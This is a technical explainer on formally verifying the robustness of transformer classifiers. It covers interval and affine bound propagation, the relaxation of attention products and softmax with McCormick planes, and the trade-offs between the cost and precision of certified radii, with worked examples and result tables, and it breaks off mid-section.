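# Scaling formal verification to large transformers: planar bounds, precision and cost

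## What does it mean to verify that a transformer is robust?

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that its output has a given property for every input in a given set. The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that the predicted class of a correctly classified input stays the same under every change up to some small size. Testing can't prove this, because the allowed changes form a continuum and each test covers only one point.

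Research on robustness verification started with simple feed-forward networks and later turned to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for them. Attention layers cause most of the difficulty because they multiply pairs of numbers that both change when the input changes. A verifier has to enclose each product within simpler bounds. Tight bounds take a lot of computation, and bounds that are faster to compute are less precise. This trade-off strongly affects how large a transformer anyone can verify and how much change to the input the proof allows.

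### The network

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most verification work covers only the encoder, the half that processes a whole input at once, because a classifier needs only an encoder.

The encoder's input is a sequence of n vectors, one per token. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and a learned table (the embedding) assigns a vector to each. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into square patches, flattens the pixels of each patch and maps them linearly to a vector. The rest of the network is nearly the same as for text. Both designs add a position vector to each token to preserve the order. The image version also puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and the classifier takes the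 final state of that vector as its input.

Write the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X. An attention layer multiplies X by three learned matrices to obtain queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of each query and key vector. Entry (i, j) of QKᵀ is the dot product of query i with key j, a sum of d products. Dividing by √d stops these scores from growing with d. Softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is then the average of all the value vectors under those weights. Several such computations (heads) run in parallel with their own matrices, and one more matrix merges their results.

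A feed-forward layer follows attention and acts on each token separately. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function, and a second linear map. The nonlinear function is ReLU, max(0, t), in the original design and GELU, a similar but smoother function, in the image version. Attention and the feed-forward layer each have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Layer normalisation subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It is applied after each of these two layers in the original design and before each in the image version. An encoder repeats this block several times and ends in a linear classifier that gives one score per class.

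Verified models often differ slightly from this design. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation because it loosened their bounds, and reported comparable accuracy without it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) also omits this division.

ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and 86 million parameters. Splitting a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 patches, or 197 tokens with the class token. Computing the attention scores in one layer then takes 197² × 768 multiplications, about 30 million, and multiplying the attention weights by the values takes as many again. Both factors in each of these multiplications depend on the input.

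### The property

Verification starts with an input X₀, its correct class y, and a choice of which tokens may change. Each of these tokens may move by at most ε, measured in an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest coordinate in absolute value, the ℓ₂ norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. For text, the embedding vector moves, not the word itself. The set of allowed inputs is called S(ε).

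If f_k(X) is the score of class k, the margin is

m(X) = f_y(X) − max f_k(X), with the maximum over all k ≠ y.

A network that gives the correct class a score of 3.1 and the runner-up 1.9 has a margin of 1.2 at that input. The network is robust at X₀ within ε exactly when the minimum of m(X) over S(ε) is positive. But m is nonconvex, and computing this minimum exactly is NP-hard even for plain ReLU networks.

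### Attacks and certificates

An attack tests robustness by searching S(ε) for an input where the margin is zero or negative, for instance by following the gradient of the margin downhill. If it finds one, the network isn't robust within ε. If it finds none, such an input may still exist.

The lowest margin found in a sample of inputs is never below the true minimum. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use such a sampled minimum to gauge how close an input is to failure, and they state explicitly that it is not a certificate. A certificate requires a lower bound on the margin that holds over all of S(ε). If that bound is positive, no counterexample exists in S(ε).

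The same squeeze applies to distances. Let the true radius be the distance up to which the margin really does stay positive. Every ε with a proof lies below it, and the distance of every successful attack lies at or above it. Hence

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ distance of the nearest successful attack,

where the certified radius is the largest ε for which a given verifier finds a proof. For small ReLU networks Troxell and colleagues compute the true radius exactly, with a mixed-integer program, and use it to check other tools. For transformers of any size, researchers generally have only the two ends.

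### Soundness and completeness

A verifier returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a property that fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property.

Most transformer verifiers are sound and incomplete. They compute a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that encloses the exact set of outputs the network can produce, and take the lowest margin L anywhere in it. Because the relaxation includes every real output, L cannot exceed the true minimum margin. If L is positive, the property holds. If L is negative, the point with the negative margin may be one that no input produces, which Liu and colleagues call a false alarm.

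Suppose the true minimum margin is 0.4. A tight relaxation might give L = 0.1, which proves robustness. A loose one might give L = −1.3, in which case the verifier returns "unknown". No valid relaxation gives L = 0.5, because L can't exceed the true minimum. A loose relaxation can therefore make a verifier fail to prove a true property, but it can't make it prove a false one.

Branch and bound restores completeness by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each until it proves every case or finds a counterexample, though in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially. Completeness by itself is worth little, as a remark in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows. The paper defines completeness slightly differently, requiring only that a verifier return "true" whenever the property is true. An attack meets that definition if it returns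 "true" whenever it finds no counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove the property.

An algorithm can be sound on paper and its implementation can still give wrong results, for two reasons. One is ordinary bugs. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong result. Even so, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. The counts run from 1 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for an early prototype. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues got around this by building test cases with known answers, and found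 a bug that had made a popular verifier return false proofs. The developers have since fixed it.

The other problem is that proofs normally treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers run it with rounding. In double precision, rounding down, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences in precision or order of operations and change their predictions accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier in the tests. Building such a network takes a malicious designer, but a certificate still covers only the mathematical model, and extending it to the deployed program requires further argument.

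### Interval propagation

The simplest sound method is interval propagation. It starts from an interval for each input coordinate and computes an interval for every later number in the network, one layer at a time. For a linear layer y = Wx + b, with x between l and u in each coordinate, split W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. Then

lower bound of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,
upper bound of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

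Each bound pairs every weight with the worst end of the matching interval. The bounds are exact for any one output alone, but the analysis loses precision when a later layer combines several outputs.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

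The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2]. Interval propagation correctly bounds y₁ and y₂ within [−2, 2], but then adds these intervals to get [−4, 4], which is twice as wide as the true range. The result is too wide because adding the intervals ignores that y₁ and y₂ share their inputs. For z to equal 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, which is impossible because x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1.

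An interval bound this loose can make a proof fail. If a network's margin were z + 3, its true minimum would be 1, so the network would be robust. But the interval bound would be −1, so the verifier would return "unknown".

The loss also compounds across layers. If the same two-by-two layer (sum, then difference) is applied ten times, the true range of each output is [−32, 32], but interval propagation doubles the width at each layer and returns [−1024, 1024].

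The same problem occurs with nonlinear functions. Troxell and colleagues use pairs of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c. The difference is never negative because ReLU never decreases. If s is in [−1, 1], b = 0.5 and c = 0, the difference lies in [0, 0.5], but bounding the two terms separately gives [0, 1.5] minus [0, 1], which is [−1, 1.5].

A transformer has many shared inputs of this sort. The same token vector supplies a query, a key and a value, and the weights in a softmax row must add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Separate intervals lose these dependencies. Affine bound propagation carries linear functions of the input instead of intervals, so it keeps the linear part of the dependencies and recovers z = 2x₁ exactly in the example above.

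### From yes or no to a radius

A verifier checks robustness at one fixed ε, so researchers find a certified radius by running it repeatedly in a binary search. Liu and colleagues start at ε = 0.01 and double it until a proof fails. They then search between the largest ε with a proof and the ε where the proof failed. For a fixed number of steps, they test the midpoint of this range, which becomes the new lower end if the proof succeeds and the new upper end if it fails.

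Suppose a verifier can prove robustness up to 0.053. The runs at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 succeed and the run at 0.08 fails, so the search starts halving the bracket between 0.04 and 0.08. The run at 0.06 fails, 0.05 succeeds, 0.055 fails, 0.0525 succeeds, and so on. Ten halvings shrink the bracket's width from 0.04 to about 0.00004. The search returns the lower end because the verifier has proved robustness there.

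The procedure assumes that a smaller region never gets a looser enclosure, so success at one ε implies success at every smaller one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explicitly assumes this monotonicity for its relaxations. If the assumption fails, the search may miss a larger radius that the verifier could have proved, but the radius it returns is still valid.

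A certified radius therefore depends on the verifier as well as on the network and the input. Among sound methods applied to the same network and input, the one that certifies the larger radius is more precise. Shi and colleagues measured radii for small transformers with 4 attention heads, trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They perturbed one word vector at a time, measuring distance in the ℓ₂ norm, and averaged the radii over word positions and over ten correctly classified test sentences. For the attack, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a substitute and recorded the nearest one that flipped the prediction.

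| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, affine bounds | Nearest successful word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Interval propagation certifies radii too small to be useful here. Each added layer shrinks the certified radius by a factor of several hundred or more, and at three layers the affine bounds certify a radius about a hundred million times larger. The radius certified by the affine bounds also shrinks relative to the attack distance, from 48% at one layer to 7% at three.

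It is hard to tell from these numbers how much of that remaining gap comes from the verifier, because the attack tries only real words, and a vector that matches no word might flip the prediction at a much smaller distance. Still, the attack distance hardly changes with depth, while the certified radius falls almost sevenfold. Most of that fall probably comes from relaxation error building up through the layers rather than from deeper networks being more fragile.

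## How are affine bounds carried through a transformer?

Backward bound propagation produces the affine bounds in the table above. It starts with the margin at the network's output and works back to the input, substituting affine bounds for one operation at a time. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) gave the method a general form for feed-forward networks and named it CROWN. CROWN is the core of α,β-CROWN, the VNN-COMP winner.

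### One step back

Let z_k be the vector of values after operation k, so that z₀ is the input x. Suppose the verifier already has a lower bound on the margin that is affine in z_k:

m ≥ Λ_k z_k + c_k,

where Λ_k is a row of coefficients and c_k is a number. At the output such a bound is exact. The margin against one rival class is the difference of two scores, so Λ has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. With several rivals, the verifier runs one pass for each. Starting from the difference gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately.

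Now suppose every entry of z_k has an affine lower and upper bound in terms of the previous values:

A z_{k−1} + s ≤ z_k ≤ B z_{k−1} + t.

Split Λ_k into its positive entries Λ⁺ and its negative entries Λ⁻. Then m ≥ Λ_{k−1} z_{k−1} + c_{k−1}, with

Λ_{k−1} = Λ⁺A + Λ⁻B,
c_{k−1} = c_k + Λ⁺s + Λ⁻t.

The margin falls when a value with a positive coefficient decreases or a value with a negative coefficient increases. A lower bound on the margin therefore uses the lower bounds of values with positive coefficients and the upper bounds of values with negative coefficients. An upper bound on the margin reverses these choices. For a linear layer z_k = W z_{k−1} + b, both bounds equal the layer itself, so this step is exact.

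In a transformer, many values feed more than one operation, for example through residual connections. The verifier adds up the coefficients from all the operations that use a value before it steps further back. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare this to how backpropagation computes gradients, and one pass takes about as long as a backpropagation pass.

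### From an affine function to a number

At the input, the verifier holds m ≥ Λ₀x + c₀ for every x in S(ε). Write x = x₀ + δ, where the ℓp norm of δ is at most ε. The smallest value that Λ₀δ can take is −ε‖Λ₀‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The final bound is therefore

L = Λ₀x₀ + c₀ − ε‖Λ₀‖_q,

and the matching upper bound has a plus sign before ε. For ℓ∞ changes, q is 1: in the worst case every coordinate moves by the full ε against the sign of its coefficient. For ℓ₂ changes, q is 2. For ℓ₁ changes, q is ∞, because the worst case spends the whole of ε on the coordinate with the largest coefficient. If several tokens may change, each by up to ε, the verifier subtracts one such term per token.

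Λ₀ and c₀ depend on ε, because a larger input region widens the ranges of values inside the network and so changes the affine bounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the certified radius by bisection, since they can't solve the formula as a linear equation in ε.

### The ReLU relaxation

Let the input t of a ReLU lie in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the function equals t, and if u ≤ 0 it equals 0, so neither case needs a relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the standard bounds are

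a·t ≤ max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope a can be chosen. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On image classifiers with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues' rule certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's but took about twice as long.

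Other functions of one variable can be bounded similarly. Where a function is convex, the line through its endpoints bounds it from above and any tangent bounds it from below. Where it is concave, the roles are reversed.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, centred at x₀ = (2, 1), and let each input change by up to ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. So x₁ is in [1, 3] and x₂ is in [0, 2]. The hidden layer computes

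y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(y₁), h₂ = ReLU(y₂).

Since y₁ lies in [1, 5], h₁ = y₁ exactly. But y₂ lies in [−1, 3], so h₂ needs the relaxation a·y₂ ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.75y₂ + 0.75.

Let the margin against a first rival class be h₁ − h₂ + 1. The coefficient of h₂ is negative, so its upper line goes in:

h₁ − h₂ + 1 ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 + 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25.

At the centre this equals 2.5. The ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients is 2, so the lower bound is L = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Because L is positive, this rival can't win. The true minimum is 1. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which is too loose to rule out the rival.

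Let the margin against a second rival be h₂ − 0.5h₁ + 2.25. Here h₂ has a positive coefficient, so its lower line goes in:

h₂ − 0.5h₁ + 2.25 ≥ (a − 0.5)x₁ − (a + 0.5)x₂ + 2.25.

At the centre this equals a + 0.75, and the ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients is |a − 0.5| + a + 0.5. Subtracting the norm from the centre value gives L = 0.25 − |a − 0.5|. With a = 0.5 the bound is 0.25, which is the true minimum. With a = 0 or a = 1 it is −0.25, and the proof fails. The area rule picks a = 1 because 3 > 1. So the slope that gives the smallest area doesn't always give the best margin, and later verifiers tune the slope for each proof.

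### Intermediate bounds

In the example, we needed the range of y₂ before we could relax h₂. Such ranges, called intermediate bounds, are easy to find in the first layer. For deeper layers, according to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest method is to run a full backward pass from each value, treating it as the output.

These extra passes take up most of the running time. In a feed-forward network with m layers of n neurons, bounding all of layer k means carrying an n × n matrix of coefficients back through k layers, at about n³ multiplications per layer. The total over all layers grows as m²n³. This was still practical for the networks of 2018. Zhang and colleagues handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

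### Why attention is harder

In a feed-forward layer, every weight is a constant and each nonlinear step is a function of a single number. Attention, however, multiplies two varying numbers, and its softmax divides one varying number by another. Bounding a product of two varying numbers requires planes over the rectangle of possible factor pairs, rather than two lines.

Attention also mixes the tokens. Suppose only one word vector may change. In the first layer only that token's query, key and value change, but every other token attends to it, so every token's output may change. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that all positions vary from the second layer on. A backward pass that starts at one token must therefore track coefficients for every token in the earlier layers.

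Shi and colleagues dealt with the products through a closed-form plane and with the mixing through a different order of computation.

### One plane per product

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Since x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a lower plane, and (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper plane:

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,
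xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

For x in [1, 3] and y in [−1, 2], the lower plane for the product xy is −x + y + 1. It equals xy at three corners of the rectangle, but at the fourth, (3, 2), the plane is 0 and xy is 6. The average gap over the rectangle is 1.5, a quarter of the rectangle's area, and this ratio is the same for every rectangle.

Shi and colleagues proved that no other plane below the product has a smaller average gap. The proof uses the fact that xy minus a plane is a saddle, which has no minimum strictly inside the rectangle. A plane is therefore valid if it lies below the product at the four corners, and the best plane follows from four inequalities. A second lower plane, touching the product at (3, 2), has the same average gap, but the method always uses the first. A formula gives each plane in constant time. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for its planes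 by gradient descent, which would be too slow for the number of products in attention.

A score is a sum of d products divided by √d, so the verifier adds the d lower planes, adds the d upper planes, and divides each sum by √d. This gives affine bounds on the score in terms of one query and one key, but the gaps in the bounds on each product also add up.

### Softmax in four steps

No such formula covers division, because the gap between x/y and a plane can be smallest in the interior of the rectangle, where checking the corners would miss it. Shi and colleagues therefore split softmax into operations that they could bound:

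1. Bound the exponential of each score, with the line through the endpoints above and a tangent below.
2. Add these bounds across the row to bound the denominator.
3. Bound the reciprocal of the denominator, again with a line above and a tangent below.
4. Multiply each exponential by the reciprocal, using the product planes.

A fifth operation, the product of weights and values, uses the same planes again.

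The tangent in the first step can't always touch the curve at the middle of the interval, because the denominator's lower bound must stay above zero for its reciprocal to have a finite upper bound. A tangent to eᵗ at the point d is positive over all of [l, u] only if d < l + 1, so the method uses the midpoint or l + 0.99, whichever is smaller. This makes the lower bound loose when a score has a wide range. For a score in [−3, 3], the tangent touches at −2.01, and at 3 it gives a lower bound of 0.8, while the true value is 20.1. Later methods bound softmax more tightly.

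### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

A verifier can also carry affine bounds forwards, storing a lower and an upper affine function of the input for every value and using them to build the next layer's functions. This takes less computation but gives looser bounds. Suppose a network computes h = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1] and later subtracts h from itself, which gives 0. A backward pass adds the coefficients 1 and −1 of h, gets 0, and does not need to relax the ReLU. A forward pass has already replaced h with two different functions, such as 0 below and 0.5x + 0.5 above. Subtracting each from the other gives the range [−1, 1].

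Shi and colleagues combined forward and backward propagation. Inside attention layers, the verifier carries bounds forward as affine functions of the input tokens that may change. Elsewhere it carries them backward, but only as far as the output of the nearest earlier attention layer, where it substitutes the stored functions to express the bounds in terms of the input. Between attention layers the network processes each token separately, so a backward pass from one token involves no others.

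For m operations and n tokens, a purely backward method computes on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices, because each starting token connects to every earlier one. The combined method needs about m²n. But the stored functions grow with the number of tokens that may change, so the saving is largest when only one or two words change.

To compare the three methods, the researchers shrank their models' hidden sizes by 75%, since the purely backward method was too expensive otherwise. They changed one word vector at a time, and measured these average radii in the ℓ₂ norm:

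| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time (s) | SST radius | SST time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is a set of film-review sentences. The combined method was almost as precise as the backward method and ran five to seven times faster.

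### Layer normalisation without the division

Layer normalisation caused a separate problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (x_i − μ)², where μ is the vector's mean. When the range of x_i − μ includes zero, the method's lower bound on the square is 0. If this happens for many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to 0, and dividing by it produces a very large upper bound.

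This is why Shi and colleagues removed the division. The effect on Yelp models, again for one word and the ℓ₂ norm, was large:

| Layers | Normalisation | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest successful word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| 1 | Without division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| 2 | Without division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 |

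The nearest successful substitution is about 15 times further away in the standard models, so the radii alone understate the difference. Relative to that distance, the one-layer certified radius rises from about 0.1% to 48%. Accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point on Yelp and rises slightly on SST. But the division has to be removed before training, so this doesn't help verify an existing model that includes it, and a certificate for the simplified network doesn't apply to the standard one.

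### What the first verifier certified

Shi and colleagues trained the models for their main experiments from scratch, with vectors of length 256 and feed-forward layers of width 512. They left out large pre-trained models such as BERT, a widely used text encoder, because they judged them too hard to verify tightly. Besides the Yelp results above, the average certified radii include:

| Setting | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
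|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one word, ℓ₁ | 1.809 | 0.512 | 0.284 |
| Yelp, one word, ℓ∞ | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Yelp, two words, ℓ₂ | 0.290 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| SST, one word, ℓ₂ | 0.454 | 0.315 | 0.173 |
| SST, two words, ℓ₂ | 0.229 | 0.149 | 0.083 |

The bounds loosen less with depth on the SST models than on the Yelp models. At three layers, the one-word ℓ₂ radius on SST is still 29% of the distance to the nearest successful substitution, against 7% on Yelp. So the looseness of the bounds depends on the trained weights and the sentences as well as on depth. The two-word tests used sentences of at most 16 tokens, while the one-word tests allowed up to 32, so the drop from one word to two may partly reflect the difference in sentence length.

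Interval propagation did no better on SST than on Yelp, with an ℓ₂ radius of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at three layers. Its one-word radii are identical for all three norms because intervals include only how far each coordinate can move, which is ε in every case. Affine bounds use the dual norm, which lets them benefit from the smaller ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ regions.

The researchers also tested whether the certified radii reflect which words the model relies on. If a prediction depends heavily on a word, it should tolerate only a small change to that word's vector. SST labels words from very negative to very positive, so a label's distance from neutral, between 0 and 2, roughly measures the word's importance. Across 100 sentences, the words with the smallest radii, scaled by vector length, had an average importance of 0.57, and those with the largest averaged 0.01. Choosing words by gradient size instead gave averages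 of 0.47 and 0.40.

### Still the baseline in 2026

Two 2026 papers on tighter product bounds, by Huang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, treat the 2020 method as the state of the art and compare their own methods with it. Huang and colleagues ran the 2020 method on models of the same size as the originals and reported ℓ₂ radii on Yelp of 0.307, 0.211 and 0.130 for one, two and three layers. The radii reported in 2020 were larger at one layer and smaller at two and three. Both sets of radii come from the same verifier, but the trained models and test sentences differ, so radii from different papers can't be used to rank verifiers.

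The transformers being verified have grown modestly in size. Liu and colleagues ran the baseline on models with 8 heads and hidden size 512, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. On two A6000 GPUs, the average time per SST task was 0.06 seconds for one layer, 1.05 for three, 11.38 for six and 4.30 for TinyBERT. Huang and colleagues report up to 21 seconds to check a single radius on three layers, and they needed about 15 such queries to find a certified radius.

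### Where the cost comes from

Finding the ranges takes much more computation than building the planes from them. Bounding the query–key products requires a range for every entry of every query and key, and the number of entries grows in proportion to the number of tokens n. Bounding the exponentials requires a range for every score, and each head has n² scores. Bounding the products with the values also requires a range for each of the n² attention weights.

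The longest sentence in the 2020 experiments has 32 tokens, which with 4 heads gives 4,096 attention scores per layer. ViT-Base, with 197 tokens and 12 heads, has 465,708 per layer and about 5.6 million in all. If every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image may change, an affine bound on one score has 150,528 coefficients. The lower and upper bounds on one layer's scores then have about 140 billion coefficients in total, so memory becomes a limit as well as time.

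Deeper networks take more computation to verify because they have more values to bound and each backward pass is longer. These two effects alone should roughly quadruple the work when the depth doubles. In the timings by Liu and colleagues, going from three layers to six multiplied the time by 11 on SST and by 9 on Yelp.

A verifier can save time by computing the ranges more crudely, for instance with intervals. But the gap between a product and its plane grows with the area of the rectangle formed by the two factors' ranges, so doubling the width of both ranges quadruples the average gap. The looser planes then widen the ranges in the next layer.

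## Why does keeping the tightest planes cause exponential growth?

Shi and colleagues bound each product in attention with one plane below and one above. Two more planes are just as quick to compute, and the four together give the tightest convex enclosure of a single product. But an attention score is a sum of many products, so a verifier that keeps two lower planes for each product has to keep every combination of them, and the number of combinations doubles with each product.

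### The four planes

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Shi and colleagues' two planes come from products of differences that are never negative, such as x − l_x and u_y − y. There are four such products, and each gives a plane:

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,
(u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y,
(x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y,
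(u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y.

These are the McCormick planes, named after Garth McCormick, whose relaxation of products is used in many global optimisation solvers. Shi and colleagues use the first and the third. All four planes are valid over the whole rectangle, so at each point a verifier may take the larger of the two lower planes and the smaller of the two upper planes.

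In the earlier example, with x in [1, 3] and y in [−1, 2], the first lower plane falls 6 short of xy at the corner (3, 2). The second plane, 2x + 3y − 6, is exact at (3, 2) but falls 6 short at (1, −1), where the first is exact. Each plane is tighter than the other in one half of the rectangle.

### Why no convex enclosure is tighter

The first lower plane equals xy at every corner except (u_x, u_y), and the second equals it at every corner except (l_x, l_y). The diagonal from (l_x, u_y) to (u_x, l_y) divides the rectangle into two triangles. On each triangle, one of the two planes equals xy at all three corners.

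Any point p in one of the triangles is a weighted average of the triangle's corners. If g is a convex function that stays below xy, then g(p) is at most the same weighted average of g's values at the corners. Those values are at most the values of xy there, which the plane matches, so g(p) can't exceed the plane at p. Therefore no convex lower bound exceeds the larger of the two planes at any point, and the same argument with the other diagonal covers the upper bound.

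The four corners of the curved surface z = xy are the corners of a tetrahedron, and the four planes are its faces. The result comes from *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming* (Al-Khayyal and Falk, 1983), which introduced a branch-and-bound algorithm for minimising functions that contain a dot product.

The argument relies on x and y varying over a full rectangle. *Convexification of bilinear terms over network polytopes* (2023) describes how the McCormick planes often give weak bounds when other constraints link the variables. Attention has such constraints, since the weights in each row, which multiply the values, must add up to 1, and queries and keys come from the same tokens.

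### What the second plane gains

Let ε_x and ε_y be the half-widths of the two intervals, and let s and t be the distances of x and y from their midpoints, divided by those half-widths. Both s and t run from −1 to 1. The gap between xy and the first lower plane is the product that the plane came from:

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) = ε_xε_y(1 + s)(1 + t).

Over the rectangle, s, t and st all average 0, so the mean gap is ε_xε_y. The gap for the second lower plane is ε_xε_y(1 − s)(1 − t), which has the same mean.

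With both planes, the gap at each point is the smaller of the two:

ε_xε_y(1 + st − |s + t|).

The average of |s + t| is 2/3, so the mean gap with both planes is ε_xε_y/3, a third of the mean gap with either plane alone. The largest gap falls by a factor of four, from 4ε_xε_y at the far corner to ε_xε_y at the centre. In the example above, the mean gap falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the largest from 6 to 1.5.

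No single plane can match this. Huang and colleagues point out that the mean gap is a linear function of the plane, so any weighted average of the two lower planes also has a mean gap of ε_xε_y. They also derive the best convex quadratic lower bound, whose mean gap is still 2ε_xε_y/3.

The mean gap over the rectangle is only a rough guide to whether a proof succeeds. Huang and colleagues note that success depends on the gap at the input where the margin is smallest, and the chosen plane may be loosest there.

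The second plane also helps when the two factors depend on the same input. Suppose q = x and k = 4 − x, with x in [1, 3]. Each factor ranges over [1, 3], so interval multiplication gives [1, 9], but the product x(4 − x) only ranges over [3, 4]. The first lower plane, q + k − 1, equals 3 for every x because x cancels, so it gives the true minimum. The first upper plane, 3q + k − 3, becomes 2x + 1, which reaches 7 at x = 3. The second, q + 3k − 3, becomes 9 − 2x, which reaches 7 at x = 1. The smaller of the two is at most 5, so using both upper planes lowers the upper bound from 7 to 5.

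### Two products, four planes

Now take the smallest possible dot product, q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, and let all four variables range over [−1, 1]. The lower planes for qk are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1, and the larger of them is |q + k| − 1. Adding the bounds for the two products gives

q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ ≥ |q₁ + k₁| + |q₂ + k₂| − 2.

This bound has a kink wherever q₁ + k₁ or q₂ + k₂ changes sign, so it isn't a plane. It is the largest of four planes, one for each choice of signs:

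−(q₁ + k₁) − (q₂ + k₂) − 2,
−(q₁ + k₁) + (q₂ + k₂) − 2,
(q₁ + k₁) − (q₂ + k₂) − 2,
(q₁ + k₁) + (q₂ + k₂) − 2.

The lowest value of the combined bound is −2, which is the true minimum because the dot product equals −2 when both q's are 1 and both k's are −1. The fixed choice of Shi and colleagues, the first plane in the list, falls to −6 when all four variables equal 1, where the dot product is 2.

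The other three planes also fall to −6, each at a different corner. So running four separate proofs and keeping the best result would still give −6. To get −2, the verifier has to hold all four planes at once and find the point where the largest of them is lowest. (In this symmetric case the average of the two lower planes, the constant −1, also gives −2 in total, and methods that tune a single plane take advantage of such averages.)

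Interval multiplication also gives −2 here, because the four variables are independent. In a transformer, queries and keys share inputs, like the two factors in x(4 − x), so interval multiplication gives looser bounds than the planes.

The loss of tightness grows with the vector length d. For d products with every variable in [−1, 1], the true minimum of the dot product is −d, but the fixed planes give a lower bound of −3d. At d = 64, after division by √d = 8, the score's true minimum is −8 and its lower bound is −24. Softmax exponentiates the score, so this gap of 16 becomes a factor of e¹⁶, or about 9 million.

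### From d products to 2^d planes

The same thing happens at any length. Let A_h and B_h be the two lower planes for the h-th product. Then

Σ max(A_h, B_h) = the largest of all sums that take either A_h or B_h for each h,

because taking the larger plane in every term gives the largest total. There are two options for each of the d terms, so there are 2^d sums, and each is an affine function of the query and the key. Dividing by √d rescales them but doesn't change their number.

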